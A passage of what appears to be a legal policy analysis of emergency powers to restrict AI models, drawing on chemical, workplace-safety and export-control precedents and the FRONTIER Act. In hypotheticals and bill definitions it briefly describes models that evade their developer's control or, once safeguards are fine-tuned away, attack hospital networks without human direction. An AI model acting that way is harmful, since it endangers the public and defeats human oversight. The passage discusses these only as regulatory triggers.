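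No one had shown that the 3,200 facilities had become safe. The lapse stopped the reports and inspections that could have shown whether the facilities were becoming less secure, so supporters of renewal had to rely on increasingly outdated evidence.

A sunset for an AI designation power could have the same effect if it also ended developers' duty to report. Congress could make the reporting duty permanent and let only the power to restrict models expire. It could also keep existing designations in force for, say, a year after the power lapsed, so that a delayed vote would not lift the restrictions on every model at once.

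### A developer that finds the danger first

Suppose a developer's own staff discover that one of its models can take over industrial control systems, and no one outside the company knows. If the company says nothing, the result depends heavily on which chemical law the AI statute resembles:

| Approach | What happens to the model | What the developer gains by keeping quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Existing chemicals under the 1976 Act | It stays on sale | It keeps all its sales until the regulator finds other evidence |
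| New chemicals before 2016 | The developer can release it after 90 days | The regulator may not look closely |
| New chemicals since 2016 | It stays off the market until the regulator decides | It may get approval, if the regulator does not run its own tests |
| Significant new use rule | Current uses continue, but listed new uses must wait | It avoids attention to current uses |
| REACH candidate list | It stays on sale without warnings until the regulator lists it | Customers do not ask questions |
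| Pesticide law, as applied to DCPA | It stays on sale until the regulator enforces its request for data | It may gain years of sales |

All of these arrangements give companies some reason to withhold information, so the law also needs a direct duty to disclose. American chemical companies must already tell the EPA promptly about new evidence that a chemical presents a substantial risk. The EPA can also require companies to submit unpublished studies, as it did for 16 chemicals in a December 2024 rule that it now plans to revise, according to Bergeson & Campbell.

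A duty to hand over existing results gives developers more reason not to test, so it works properly only alongside a duty to run specified tests. A regulator could require such tests for hacking now. No agreed test exists for loss of control, so requiring a developer to prove safety in that area would amount to a ban. It would be better to require the developer to let the regulator's own staff examine the model.

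Congress could also let an AI regulator assume that a test result was unfavourable if the developer withholds or destroys it, and designate the model on that basis until the developer produces the result. Judges in ordinary lawsuits can let a jury make the same assumption about evidence a party deliberately destroyed. Congress would need to write the regulator's power into the statute, because the methylene chloride judges would not let the EPA rely on an assumption it could not support with evidence.

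## Acting before public comment and the record of emergency rules

A regulator with good evidence that an AI capability is dangerous may still be unable to act quickly. Notice and comment can take so long that anyone can download a model with the same capability before the rule is final. Congress could write a faster procedure into the AI statute. Otherwise the agency would have to rely on the good cause exception in the Administrative Procedure Act, which courts read narrowly.

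### Rule first, comments later

The exception lets an agency skip notice and comment when it finds the procedure would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". According to GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2012), agencies mostly use "impracticable" when a statutory deadline is close, "unnecessary" for technical corrections and "contrary to the public interest" in emergencies. *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026) cites an early example from the Justice Department's 1947 manual on the Act, in which air-accident investigators discover that a safety rule needs changing at once.

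An agency that uses the exception often issues an interim final rule, which works like this:

1. The agency writes the rule in its final form and includes its finding of good cause, with a brief statement of reasons.
2. It publishes the rule, which usually takes effect immediately. The agency also needs good cause to skip the usual wait of 30 or 60 days.
3. It invites comments.
4. It considers the comments and issues a final rule that confirms, changes or withdraws the interim one.

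The interim rule is binding from the second step. The Act sets no deadline for the fourth, so the interim rule stays in force indefinitely if the agency never takes that step. Skipping the proposal also frees the agency from some other duties, such as analysing the effect on small businesses.

A direct final rule is a milder shortcut. It takes effect only if nobody sends an adverse comment, so it would be useless for any AI designation that a developer opposed.

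### What courts demand

According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2025), courts are most likely to accept urgency as a reason to skip public comment when delay would threaten public health or safety and the agency has documented the threat in its record. In 1995, for example, a federal appeals court upheld emergency safety rules issued for air tours in Hawaii after a series of fatal crashes.

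The federal appeals court in Washington, however, struck down an interim EPA rule in *Mack Trucks v. EPA* (2012). The rule had let the engine maker Navistar pay a penalty and keep selling diesel engines that exceeded pollution limits. The court found that the only emergency was Navistar's difficulty, which its own choice of technology had caused. An AI regulator could expect the same result if it skipped public comment to spare a developer from a designation.

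A general appeal to public safety may also fail. The attorney general first applied the registration law in *Gundy* to past offenders through an interim rule in February 2007. Appeals courts disagreed about whether he had good cause. In *United States v. Reynolds* (2013), the Third Circuit held that he did not, because he had not shown why the public would be in more danger during a comment period than it already was. His seven-month delay in issuing the rule also made the urgency harder to believe. An AI regulator that studied a capability for seven months would have similar trouble showing urgency, so it should record when it received each piece of evidence.

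Courts also accept the exception when advance notice would cause harm. For instance, if an agency announces that it may freeze prices, sellers will raise them first. This may be the best argument for skipping comment on some AI rules, because a proposal to restrict the release of model weights would encourage developers to publish them before the rule took effect.

If the agency loses, a court can cancel the rule. But the agency can often protect itself by taking comments and issuing a final rule before the court decides. The court may then dismiss the case as moot or treat the missing proposal as a harmless error. In *Little Sisters of the Poor v. Pennsylvania* (2020), the Supreme Court upheld final rules on religious exemptions from contraceptive coverage that closely followed the interim versions. It held that the interim rules had contained everything a proposal needs and refused to consider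 whether the agencies had kept an open mind about the comments.

### How often agencies skip comment

In its 2012 review, GAO randomly sampled 1,338 rules from 2003 to 2010, including major rules, which typically affect the economy by at least $100 million a year. It estimated that agencies had issued about 35% of major rules and 44% of other rules without first publishing a proposal. When they skipped this step, agencies cited good cause for 77% of major rules and 61% of other rules.

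Few of these rules resembled a sudden restriction on a dangerous product. In 84 of the 123 major rules that GAO examined closely, a statute had allowed or required the agency to act before public comment, dictated the rule's content or set a tight deadline. About 70% of the 123 at least partly involved paying out federal money. Few people sue to stop a payment, so the high totals are weak evidence of how an emergency AI rule would fare.

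GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) covers January 2013 to January 2025. Agencies issued 128 of the 1,177 major rules in that period (about 11%) without a proposal, 116 as interim final rules and 12 as direct final rules. GAO counted only rules that carried one of those two labels, so the lower percentage doesn't show that agencies had become more careful. More than half of the 128 came in 2020 and 2021, during the Covid-19 pandemic.

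Agencies asked for comments on 115 of the 116 interim rules and received some on 109. They were much less consistent about what came next:

| Source | Rules counted | Share with no follow-up rule |
|---|---|---|
| GAO, 2012 | 77 major rules on which agencies sought comments, 2003–2010 | 34% |
| GAO, 2026 | 116 major interim final rules, 2013–2025 | 55% |
| American Action Forum, 2020 | Interim final rules under President Obama | 69% |
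| American Action Forum, 2020 | Interim final rules in President Trump's first term | 82% |

The figures that the Congressional Research Service reports from the American Action Forum, a think tank, probably overstate the difference between the two presidents, because agencies had had less time to follow up on the newer rules. The pandemic may also partly explain the rise between GAO's two reviews. Thirty of the 116 rules set terms for emergency loans to small businesses, and a final rule may have had little point once the lending ended. But even if none of those 30 had a follow-up, 34 of the other 86 (40%) would still lack one.

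GAO recommended in 2012 that the White House budget office issue guidance encouraging agencies to respond to public comments on rules they had already issued. The office disagreed, and GAO still lists the recommendation as open.

### Good cause as a way to repeal rules

The figures for 2025 do not show a clear rise in skipped comment periods. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2025), an advocacy group critical of the administration, found that about 31% of the final rules agencies issued between 20 January and 31 July 2025 had not gone through notice and comment. That is slightly below GAO's estimates for 2003 to 2010, although the methods differ.

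The more important change was that the administration wanted to use the exception to repeal rules. In April 2025 President Trump directed agencies to repeal "facially unlawful" regulations without comment where the exception allowed it. His memorandum, *Directing the Repeal of Unlawful Regulations* (White House, 2025), lists ten Supreme Court decisions for agencies to apply. It argues that keeping an unlawful rule is contrary to the public interest, and that comment is unnecessary when the law requires repeal. *Trump Administration Issues New Guidance to Boost Deregulatory Initiatives* (National Law Review, 2025) reports that in October the budget office advised agencies to use interim final rules for such repeals.

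Nachmany, in *“Good Cause” to Deregulate*, supports the policy because it would quickly bring agencies back within the limits Congress set. A critic in the Yale Journal on Regulation responds that "unnecessary" covers only routine changes that hardly matter to the public, and that advance notice of a repeal would rarely defeat its purpose. The critic's argument is stronger under current case law. An agency that decides a rule is unlawful can often still choose, for example, whether to repeal all of it or repair part of it, and comments could affect that choice.

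Hart-Curran and Kranz found that few agencies had relied on the theory by June 2026. Some had instead used good cause to postpone deadlines. On 31 July 2025 the EPA issued an interim rule that gave oil and gas companies more time to meet limits on methane. Environmental groups sued, but the EPA issued a final rule in December, after the companies had had the extension for four months. The court then dismissed the challenge to the interim rule as moot without deciding whether the EPA had had good cause. In a similar case about steel plants, the court instead combined the challenges to the interim and final rules and heard argument in May 2026.

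An AI regulator could also use an interim rule to lift a designation before public comment. Speed is useful when the designation was a mistake, but it also helps a developer that has simply lobbied well. Congress could require courts to rule on challenges to interim AI rules within weeks, whether the rules impose or remove restrictions.

### Emergency standards for the workplace

In the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, Congress gave the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) its own emergency power, which the agency has hardly used. OSHA can issue an emergency temporary standard, which binds employers as soon as it appears in the Federal Register. OSHA must first find that workers face "grave danger" from a toxic or harmful substance or a new hazard, and that the standard is necessary to protect them. The emergency standard also serves as a proposal for a permanent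 one, which OSHA must issue within six months.

The Congressional Research Service's *Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA)* (2022) lists all eleven:

| Year | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | Asbestos | Nobody challenged it |
| 1973 | Certain pesticides | Court cancelled it |
| 1973 | Fourteen carcinogens | Court upheld it for twelve and cancelled it for two |
| 1974 | Vinyl chloride | Nobody challenged it |
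| 1976 | Commercial diving | Court blocked it |
| 1977 | Benzene | Court blocked it |
| 1977 | The pesticide DBCP | Nobody challenged it |
| 1978 | Acrylonitrile | Court refused to block it |
| 1983 | Asbestos | Court blocked it |
| 2021 | Covid-19 in health care | Unions sued, and OSHA withdrew most of it after six months |
| 2021 | Covid-19 vaccination or testing | Supreme Court blocked it |

Eight of OSHA's emergency standards faced legal challenges, and courts blocked five completely and one in part. After the 1983 asbestos standard, OSHA issued no emergency standards for more than 37 years.

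#### The asbestos and vaccine cases

OSHA's 1983 standard lowered the limit on workers' exposure to asbestos. The agency estimated that exposure during the standard's six months would eventually kill 80 workers. In 1984 the Fifth Circuit accepted that OSHA could decide, as a matter of policy, what counts as a grave danger, but it found too little support for the estimate. It also doubted that the standard was necessary, because OSHA could have enforced its existing respirator rules.

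The six-month limit made OSHA's case look weaker, because the agency could rely only on the deaths that the temporary standard might prevent in that time. Ten years of exposure at the same rate would have caused 1,600 deaths. An AI regulator would face the same problem. If a capability had a 4% chance of causing a disaster in any year, the chance during a six-month order would be only about 2%.

In November 2021 OSHA issued an emergency standard requiring employers with at least 100 workers to make sure that each worker was vaccinated against Covid-19 or tested every week. Twenty-seven states and many employers sued. The Fifth Circuit blocked the standard a day after OSHA published it, the Sixth Circuit revived it in December, and the Supreme Court blocked it again on 13 January 2022. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Stays OSHA Vaccination and Testing Standard* (2022) explains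 that the justices thought the challengers were likely to win. The majority reasoned, partly on major-questions grounds, that Congress had let OSHA regulate dangers at work, but that Covid-19 was a general risk of daily life for most workers. It would have allowed narrower rules for jobs with a special risk, such as work in crowded spaces. OSHA withdrew the standard twelve days later.

OSHA lost that case mainly over the kind of danger the statute covered. An AI statute that expressly named dangerous capabilities would avoid most of that problem, but not the problems of evidence and necessity that arose in 1984.

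#### Why OSHA used the power so rarely

The six-month deadline probably mattered as much as litigation. OSHA estimated in 2012 that it needed between 26 and 63 months to turn a published proposal into a permanent standard. To meet the deadline, it would have had to work more than four times faster than its shortest estimate. In the 1970s the agency followed five emergency standards with permanent ones within a year, but later laws and court decisions added many steps. OSHA did not finish a permanent version of its 2021 health-care standard in time, and it kept only some of the standard's record-keeping rules, which it said rested on a separate power without a time limit.

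The necessity requirement can also discourage a regulator from acting when companies are already reducing a danger voluntarily. In 2006 unions asked OSHA for an emergency standard on diacetyl, a butter flavouring that researchers had linked to severe lung disease in popcorn workers. OSHA later told GAO that it might have been able to show grave danger, but that necessity was harder to prove because food companies were already using less of the chemical. An AI developer could similarly pause a release when it heard that an order was coming, then resume once the regulator lost interest. A statute could prevent this by letting the regulator disregard voluntary measures that the developer is free to reverse.

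The DEA has used a similar power far more often than OSHA, but it has up to three years to finish the permanent procedure, faces no direct challenges to its temporary orders and, except over kratom, has seldom met organised opposition. OSHA had six months to finish and faced immediate lawsuits and opposition from large employers. All of these differences made the power easier for the DEA to use, so the record can't show which mattered most. It does suggest that Congress could write an emergency power for AI that its regulator would be afraid to use. The EPA went nearly 40 years without an emergency suspension before it suspended DCPA, which suggests that OSHA's reluctance was not unique.

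### Lighter procedure for export controls

The Commerce Department has much more freedom when it restricts exports. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts its decisions under the Act from notice-and-comment rules and from ordinary arbitrary-and-capricious review. The department can therefore act at once without proving good cause, and companies have few ways to contest the result.

Congress asked for more care with new technologies. Under the same Act, officials from several departments must identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. They must consider whether other countries are developing the technology, how controls would affect American research, and whether controls would work. They must also take public comments. In November 2018 Commerce asked for comments on 14 broad categories, including AI. It never controlled AI as a whole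 on that basis, and it used quicker tools for urgent cases.

The US export-control list has a temporary category for items it does not yet cover. The Commerce Department used it in January 2020 for software that helps train neural networks to recognise objects in satellite and aerial images. Exporters needed a licence for every country except Canada. Items normally stay in the category for one year, but Commerce can extend that period. The category closely resembles temporary drug scheduling. Commerce defined the controlled software by what it was designed to do rather than by how much compute it used.

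Commerce can also tell a single company by letter that certain exports now need a licence. In August 2022 it sent such letters to the chip makers Nvidia and AMD about their most advanced AI chips, and it published a general rule about six weeks later. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that selling its H20 chip to China required a licence. Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion, mostly for inventory it could no longer sell there, and in July the administration said it would grant licences. These letters are fast and can be very specific, but competitors and the public may learn of them only if the company discloses them. The directive to Anthropic in June 2026 had the same advantages and drawbacks.

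#### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule was far broader. Commerce published it as an interim final rule on 15 January 2025, five days before President Trump took office. It required licences to export advanced chips to much of the world and, for the first time, to export the weights of the most capable closed models, defined as those trained with more than 10^26 operations. In effect, Commerce had designated a class of AI models for stricter control without a new act of Congress or a prior proposal.

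Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule, and comments were due the same day, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. On 13 May, two days before the comment period ended, Commerce announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. That day it also warned exporters that older catch-all controls could still apply to chips used to train AI models, according to Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025).

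A year later Commerce had still not rescinded the rule. It sent a rescission to the White House for review in February 2026 but withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In May 2026 GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) concluded that the press release was itself a rule, and that Commerce should have submitted it to Congress before it took effect. Commerce had argued that it was only announcing how it would use its discretion, but GAO replied that a blanket refusal to enforce the rule removed duties from everyone it covered.

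The light procedure thus made the controls easy to impose and almost as easy to drop. A new administration could also have declined to enforce a rule that had gone through full notice and comment. But under that process, Commerce would have had to answer objections before developers and chip makers started preparing to comply, and it might have narrowed the rule or built more support for it. Developers are unlikely to invest much in complying with a designation that they expect to disappear after the next election.

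### Whether later comments make up for missing earlier ones

The main argument for taking comments after issuing a rule is that an agency can protect the public immediately and still learn from its critics. In *Public Engagement in Agency Rulemaking Under the Good Cause Exemption* (2024), the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies agency procedure, argues that public participation gives agencies better information and makes their decisions more legitimate. A developer that dislikes a rule may accept it more readily if the regulator has to answer the developer's objections in public.

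GAO found in its 2012 review that agencies followed up on 51 of the 77 major rules on which they had sought comments, and changed the text of 31, most often because of the comments. In September 2009, for example, the Department of Homeland Security issued an interim rule on screening air cargo. After companies and others commented, it dropped two provisions in August 2011, which made the rule cheaper to follow.

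Sceptics reply that an agency seldom abandons a rule it has put into force. Its staff have defended the rule in public, and companies may have already spent money on compliance. After *Little Sisters*, courts will not ask whether the agency seriously considered changing the rule. Many agencies also never respond to the comments they receive. One rule in GAO's sample, which defined a pre-existing condition under the Affordable Care Act, drew 4,627 comments. The agencies had not published a response when GAO checked, although officials said the comments had informed later guidance.

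The figure of 31 changes out of 51 probably overstates how often agencies change rules after taking comments, since they may have followed up mainly on rules they were willing to change. Agencies changed 40% of all 77 rules, in response to comments or for other reasons. GAO did not record how many of these changes were reversals, and the two examples it describes were amendments that cut costs. It also did not compare interim rules with ordinary proposals, so its figures don't measure how much influence the public lost by commenting only after a rule was issued.

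Later comments can improve the details of a rule, but there is little evidence that they stop a bad one. They also have no effect when the agency fails to respond, which happened in a third to four-fifths of cases, depending on the count. The air-cargo rule is encouraging partly because a statute had ordered the department to finalise it within a set time. For AI, Congress could authorise interim rules, as Van Arsdale and Frazier suggest for updating a definition of frontier AI, and set a deadline for answering the comments.

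A deadline needs a consequence, and the simplest is for the rule to expire. The Administrative Conference of the United States distinguishes interim final rules, which stay in force until the agency acts, from temporary rules, which end on a set date or after a set event. Its *Adoption of Recommendations* (2026) asks Congress to consider how particular agencies could use temporary rules in emergencies. Agencies already issue many of them. The Yale Journal on Regulation's *Recent Rulemakings Reviewed* (2026) counted 49 temporary rules and seven interim final rules in June 2026. However, the interim final rules contained 162 separate obligations, compared with 29 in the temporary rules. Agencies evidently still prefer interim final rules when the requirements are more demanding.

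If an AI designation expired unless the regulator had answered the comments, a regulator that ignored them would lose the restriction. OSHA's experience shows the risk of combining a short time limit with a long procedure. Six months might be enough for AI if the statute required the regulator only to repeat its tests, publish what it could of the results and answer the significant comments, but not if Congress also required the hearings and economic studies that take OSHA years.

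## Emergency orders against a single AI model

Notice and comment applies to rules but not to orders, so a regulator can stop one AI model within days if a statute lets it issue an order to the developer. The order binds only that developer. If three companies sell models with the same dangerous capability, the regulator needs three orders. If it issues only one, the company that receives it will lose customers to two rivals whose models are equally dangerous. A rule designating the capability would cover all three companies but take much longer to issue.

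An order also calls for more individual process than a rule. The Supreme Court drew this distinction in two Denver tax cases. In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), it held that landowners whom the city had charged individually for the paving of a street had a right to argue their case at a hearing. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), it required no hearing when the state raised the taxable value of all property in Denver by 40%, because people can fight a general measure through politics. A rule that sets a threshold of 10^26 operations is a general measure, but an order may depend on whether one company's model will attack a hospital, and the company knows the relevant facts best and may dispute them.

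In an emergency, the government can issue an order first and hold a hearing afterwards. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining & Reclamation Association* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors shut a surface mine immediately over an imminent danger. The mine's operator could get a prompt hearing, and the government had five days to answer a request for temporary relief.

### Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act

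The bill Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July contains the most detailed emergency power of any current proposal. Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An order could apply only to certain customers, uses or means of access, or only while a particular safeguard is missing.

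The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do at least one of the following in that incident:

- give help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
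- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The Secretary normally issues a provisional order first and must replace it with a final order to keep the restriction in place:

| | Provisional order | Final order |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | Preliminary determination | Written finding with facts and reasons |
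| Technical assessment | Optional | Required if the Secretary has published relevant methods |
| Duration | Up to 45 days | 90 days, renewable on a new finding |
| Publication | Not required | Required, with redactions |
| Court review | Constitutional claims only, until there is a final order | Available at once |

No clause requires the Secretary to publish testing methods, and a Secretary who wants to avoid writing technical assessments has a reason not to. Congress could fix this by setting a deadline for publishing the methods.

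#### Notice, hearing and burden of proof

Before issuing a provisional order, the Secretary must give the developer notice, a chance to fix the problem and a chance to be heard. The Secretary can skip these steps if the risk is too imminent, but must explain why in writing and promptly offer the developer a chance to fix the problem after issuing the order. Every order must state what would end it and describe any corrective action that would remove the risk.

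The developer has 10 days from receiving a provisional order to request a hearing, and the Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request. The developer can see all the information behind the order. The Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, but the bill does not define that phrase. The Secretary chooses the hearing officer, so the hearing is more a way to correct mistakes than an independent check.

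A developer may separately apply to have the order lifted, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days, almost three times as long as the mining law allowed for answering a request for temporary relief. A court would want some explanation for the difference, though evidence about an AI model may be harder to assess than evidence about a dangerous mine.

#### Courts

The federal district court in Washington would hear all challenges to emergency orders. It would have to set a schedule within 10 days of a challenge and move as fast as it can. It would apply arbitrary-and-capricious review, and the order would stay in force unless the court suspended it. This is close to the safer arrangement that *Touby* suggests, in which the developer can sue at once without first breaking the order.

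Developers have much weaker protection against provisional orders. If the Secretary lets one lapse without issuing a final order, no court can review the evidence for it. The wording also seems to stop a developer prosecuted for violating a provisional order from contesting the order as a defence, even though a wilful violation could lead to up to 10 years in prison. Justice Marshall considered that defence essential to his vote in *Touby*. Congress could remove this problem by expressly allowing the defence in criminal cases.

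#### Congress, penalties and other federal powers

The Secretary must send each order to the commerce and judiciary committees of both houses within three days, and report on the use of the power twice a year. Congress would therefore at least learn about provisional orders that the public might never see.

The civil penalty for violating an order is up to $10 million, and each day counts as a new violation, so ignoring a single restriction for 45 days could cost a developer $450 million. That would deter most developers, but a model earning more than $300 million a month would bring in more than the maximum penalty each day. The possibility of prison is probably a stronger deterrent for that developer's executives.

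Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to stop any other action that rested substantially on that ground. This limit might not prevent a repeat of the June export controls on Anthropic's models, because officials could say their aim was to keep a technology from foreign rivals. They might use a similar argument to keep the unpublished review scheme, which Conner describes as de facto licensing.

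### From referral to expiry

Suppose the bill is law and a very large developer lets business customers fine-tune its leading model. The developer's licensed auditor discovers that customers can use this service to remove the model's safeguards, after which it will attack hospital networks without human direction. The case might go like this:

- Day 0: The auditor concludes that the safeguards are inadequate and the risk is imminent.
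- Day 3: The auditor refers the case to the Secretary, just within the 72-hour limit.
- Day 5: The Secretary notifies the developer and gives it three days to fix the problem. The bill sets no minimum.
- Day 8: The fix fails. The Secretary serves a provisional order that suspends the fine-tuning service but leaves the rest of the model on sale.
- Day 18: The developer asks for a hearing on the last possible day.
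- Day 48: The Secretary upholds the order, again on the last possible day.
- Day 50: The Secretary issues a final order with a full written finding.
- Day 52: The developer sues. The court declines to suspend the order while it considers the case.
- Day 110: The developer says it has repaired the service and applies to have the order lifted.
- Day 124: The Secretary refuses, because a new test has found another way around the safeguards.
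- Day 140: The developer has made a second repair, but nobody has finished testing it. The Secretary has made no new finding, so the order expires.

After being closed for 132 days, the service reopens even though no one has shown that it is safe. This default protects the developer from an indefinite suspension based on old evidence, but it requires a regulator that can finish its tests on time.

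The most dangerous deadline is day 53, when the provisional order would lapse. The Secretary can issue a final order only while a provisional one is in force, and if the developer requests a hearing, the Secretary must decide the hearing first. If that decision came on day 54, the service would already have reopened. The Secretary could not issue another provisional order without materially different facts, and no other federal official could act on the same ground. Congress could allow one short extension when the developer waits until the last few days to request a hearing.

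The 72-hour duty also covers only the largest developers, because only they must hire a licensed auditor. Even they may not have one at first, because the government has 180 days to write the licensing rules, and existing developers then have a year from the first auditor's licence to hire one. The Secretary could use section 8 as soon as the bill became law, but until developers had auditors, would have to rely on other evidence, such as the developers' own incident reports.

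### Orders to fix a problem

If an auditor finds a serious fault that isn't yet an emergency, the July bill gives the developer 14 days to describe what it will do about the auditor's recommendations. The auditor then has seven days to judge whether that is enough. The developer can be fined for failing to respond or for misleading the government, but the bill doesn't require it to carry out the recommendations. The Secretary has little power to act until the fault becomes an imminent catastrophic risk.

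Representative Trahan's revision of November 2026 adds corrective orders, which could close this gap. Ordering a developer to repair a fault is usually far less disruptive than stopping its model, so it makes sense to require weaker evidence, just as a milder restriction lowered the break-even probability in the drug-scheduling section's example. The July bill already requires auditors to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and that standard would suit corrective orders. The test for an emergency order does not mention benefits.

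A different danger with corrective orders is that an official could send the same one to every developer, creating a general rule without notice and comment. Congress could allow identical orders for a few months and require the government to propose a rule if it wanted to keep the requirement. Congress could also treat a developer's failure to obey a corrective order as evidence for an emergency order.

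### Other proposals

Four other proposals contain a similar power:

| Proposal | Who decides | Trigger | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | House bill, July 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | Possible catastrophic harm | House bill, July 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act | Not named in the sponsors' announcement | "Serious and immediate danger" | Outline, November 2026 |
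| Anthropic's draft | Commerce Department | Imminent catastrophic risk | Company proposal, reported in October 2026 |
| California's recommendations | State government | Imminent catastrophe | Recommendations, November 2026 |

None of them is law. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, differs most from section 8. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The department would consult the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence. Office of Rep. Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) describes escalating responses,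 from slowing a model down to limiting access, suspending it and shutting it off. Ignoring a shutdown order could cost up to $20 million a day, twice the FRONTIER Act's figure.

The bill would also require developers to build and maintain ways to carry out such an order, including cutting off users and stopping a model completely. They would have to preserve model weights and activity records after certain incidents, which would help a regulator prove its case. Section 8 has no comparable duty to prepare, so a developer might receive an order it had never practised carrying out.

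The two bills cover different companies. The Kill Switch Act would generally apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop. A well-funded start-up with a powerful model and no sales would not be covered. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act applies regardless of the developer's revenue, but only to models above 10^26 operations, a threshold that officials could raise but not lower. If Congress passed both bills in their current form, the FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause could block many of Homeland Security's orders unless the Kill Switch Act expressly referred to section 8.

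Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published their outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Jacobs, 2026) promises targeted emergency authority, due process and freedom for states to pass stronger laws. The sponsors were still asking experts for advice on the wording. The emergency trigger, "serious and immediate danger", could cover harms well below 50 casualties, which makes it broader but vaguer than section 8's.

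Anthropic's draft is much closer to the FRONTIER Act. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, the draft uses the same figures of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage and would in effect make the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model. After the June export controls, Anthropic has an obvious interest in limiting that power to one agency, but a single published procedure would also be easier for courts and Congress to supervise than improvised directives.

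California's recommendations of 18 November would add emergency shutdowns to baseline safety standards set by the state. The FRONTIER Act might allow the shutdown power, because its exclusivity clause applies only to federal officials and its limits on state law cover transparency, auditing and incident reporting. But those limits would stop California from imposing new audit and reporting duties, so the state might have to base its orders on evidence gathered under federal law.

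Of these proposals, the FRONTIER Act is by far the most specific about duration and review. Lieu's announcement mentions no expiry date or appeal process, and the SAFE AI Act's sponsors have promised due process but did not describe it in their announcement. Duration and review matter more for a complete shutdown than for any milder measure, so they are the first things to look for in the final texts.

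### Is the threshold too high?

Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports that Anthropic's draft angered critics, who called it autocratic and objected that it would let technology companies decide how many deaths are acceptable. They are right that a technology company proposed the number. But under the FRONTIER Act's version, the Secretary can act before anyone dies. The Secretary must find a material risk of an incident on that scale, and serious injuries count as well as deaths.

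The stronger objection is that a trigger based on single incidents misses smaller attacks that add up, as in the earlier ransomware example. Congress could fix this by counting related incidents together, such as all misuses of the same capability within a year.

A high threshold is reasonable for a power to shut down a product that millions of people may use. But it leaves a serious gap if the government has no weaker power for smaller dangers, which is another argument for corrective orders.

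### What "imminent" means

Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* argues that recent state and federal proposals assume somebody can recognise an imminent catastrophe but do not specify what evidence would show it. The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk almost circularly, as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* repeats this without giving a period of time.

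The definition is very broad if read literally. A catastrophic risk is a risk of disaster, so any such risk that exists today is "present", even if the disaster is years away. A developer would argue that this reading makes the word "imminent" meaningless and that the disaster itself must be close. Other parts of the bill suggest a reading between these two. The Secretary must normally give notice and a chance to fix the problem, so the sponsors evidently expected some imminent risks to leave time for both. After *Loper Bright*, judges would choose among these readings themselves.

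Suppose tests show that a model can help a novice make a dangerous virus, but there is no sign that anyone is trying. The Secretary can act now under the literal reading, but under the developer's reading must wait for evidence of a plot, by which time an order may be useless.

A better definition could count a risk as imminent if the harm might happen, or become impossible to prevent, before a corrective order or a rule could take effect. That would cover the virus example if the developer was about to publish the model's weights, but perhaps not if the developer could repair the safeguards within a week.

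Some critics think any emergency power comes too late. In a September letter published by ARI (2026), a coalition asked senators for binding safety standards and more examination of models before deployment. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wanted to add rules on containing models, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). Supporters of section 8 can answer that it covers development and internal use, so the Secretary could stop a model before its release. But the Secretary has to learn about the danger first. An emergency power works best as a backup to routine testing, which would make emergencies rarer and provide the evidence when one occurred.

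### Misuse of the power

A Secretary could use an emergency order to punish a company that had angered the president. The order would have to state a reason and reach Congress within three days, but the company could be shut out of an important market for 45 days before a judge saw the evidence. If the model earned $100 million a month, even a baseless order would cost the company about $150 million.

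The threat of an order may be as powerful as the order itself, but the Secretary has to inform Congress only after issuing one. An official could therefore send a notice, extract a change that had little to do with safety and then drop the matter without telling anybody. Requiring the Secretary to report notices as well as orders would make this harder to hide.

The sponsors' earlier draft gave the decision to judges. According to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, that draft would have let a state or federal attorney general ask a court to block a model that an auditor had found too dangerous to release. This would protect better against political misuse, and it need not be slow, because courts can issue temporary restraining orders within hours. But a judge would have to assess unfamiliar technical evidence almost immediately, perhaps after hearing only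 the government's experts.

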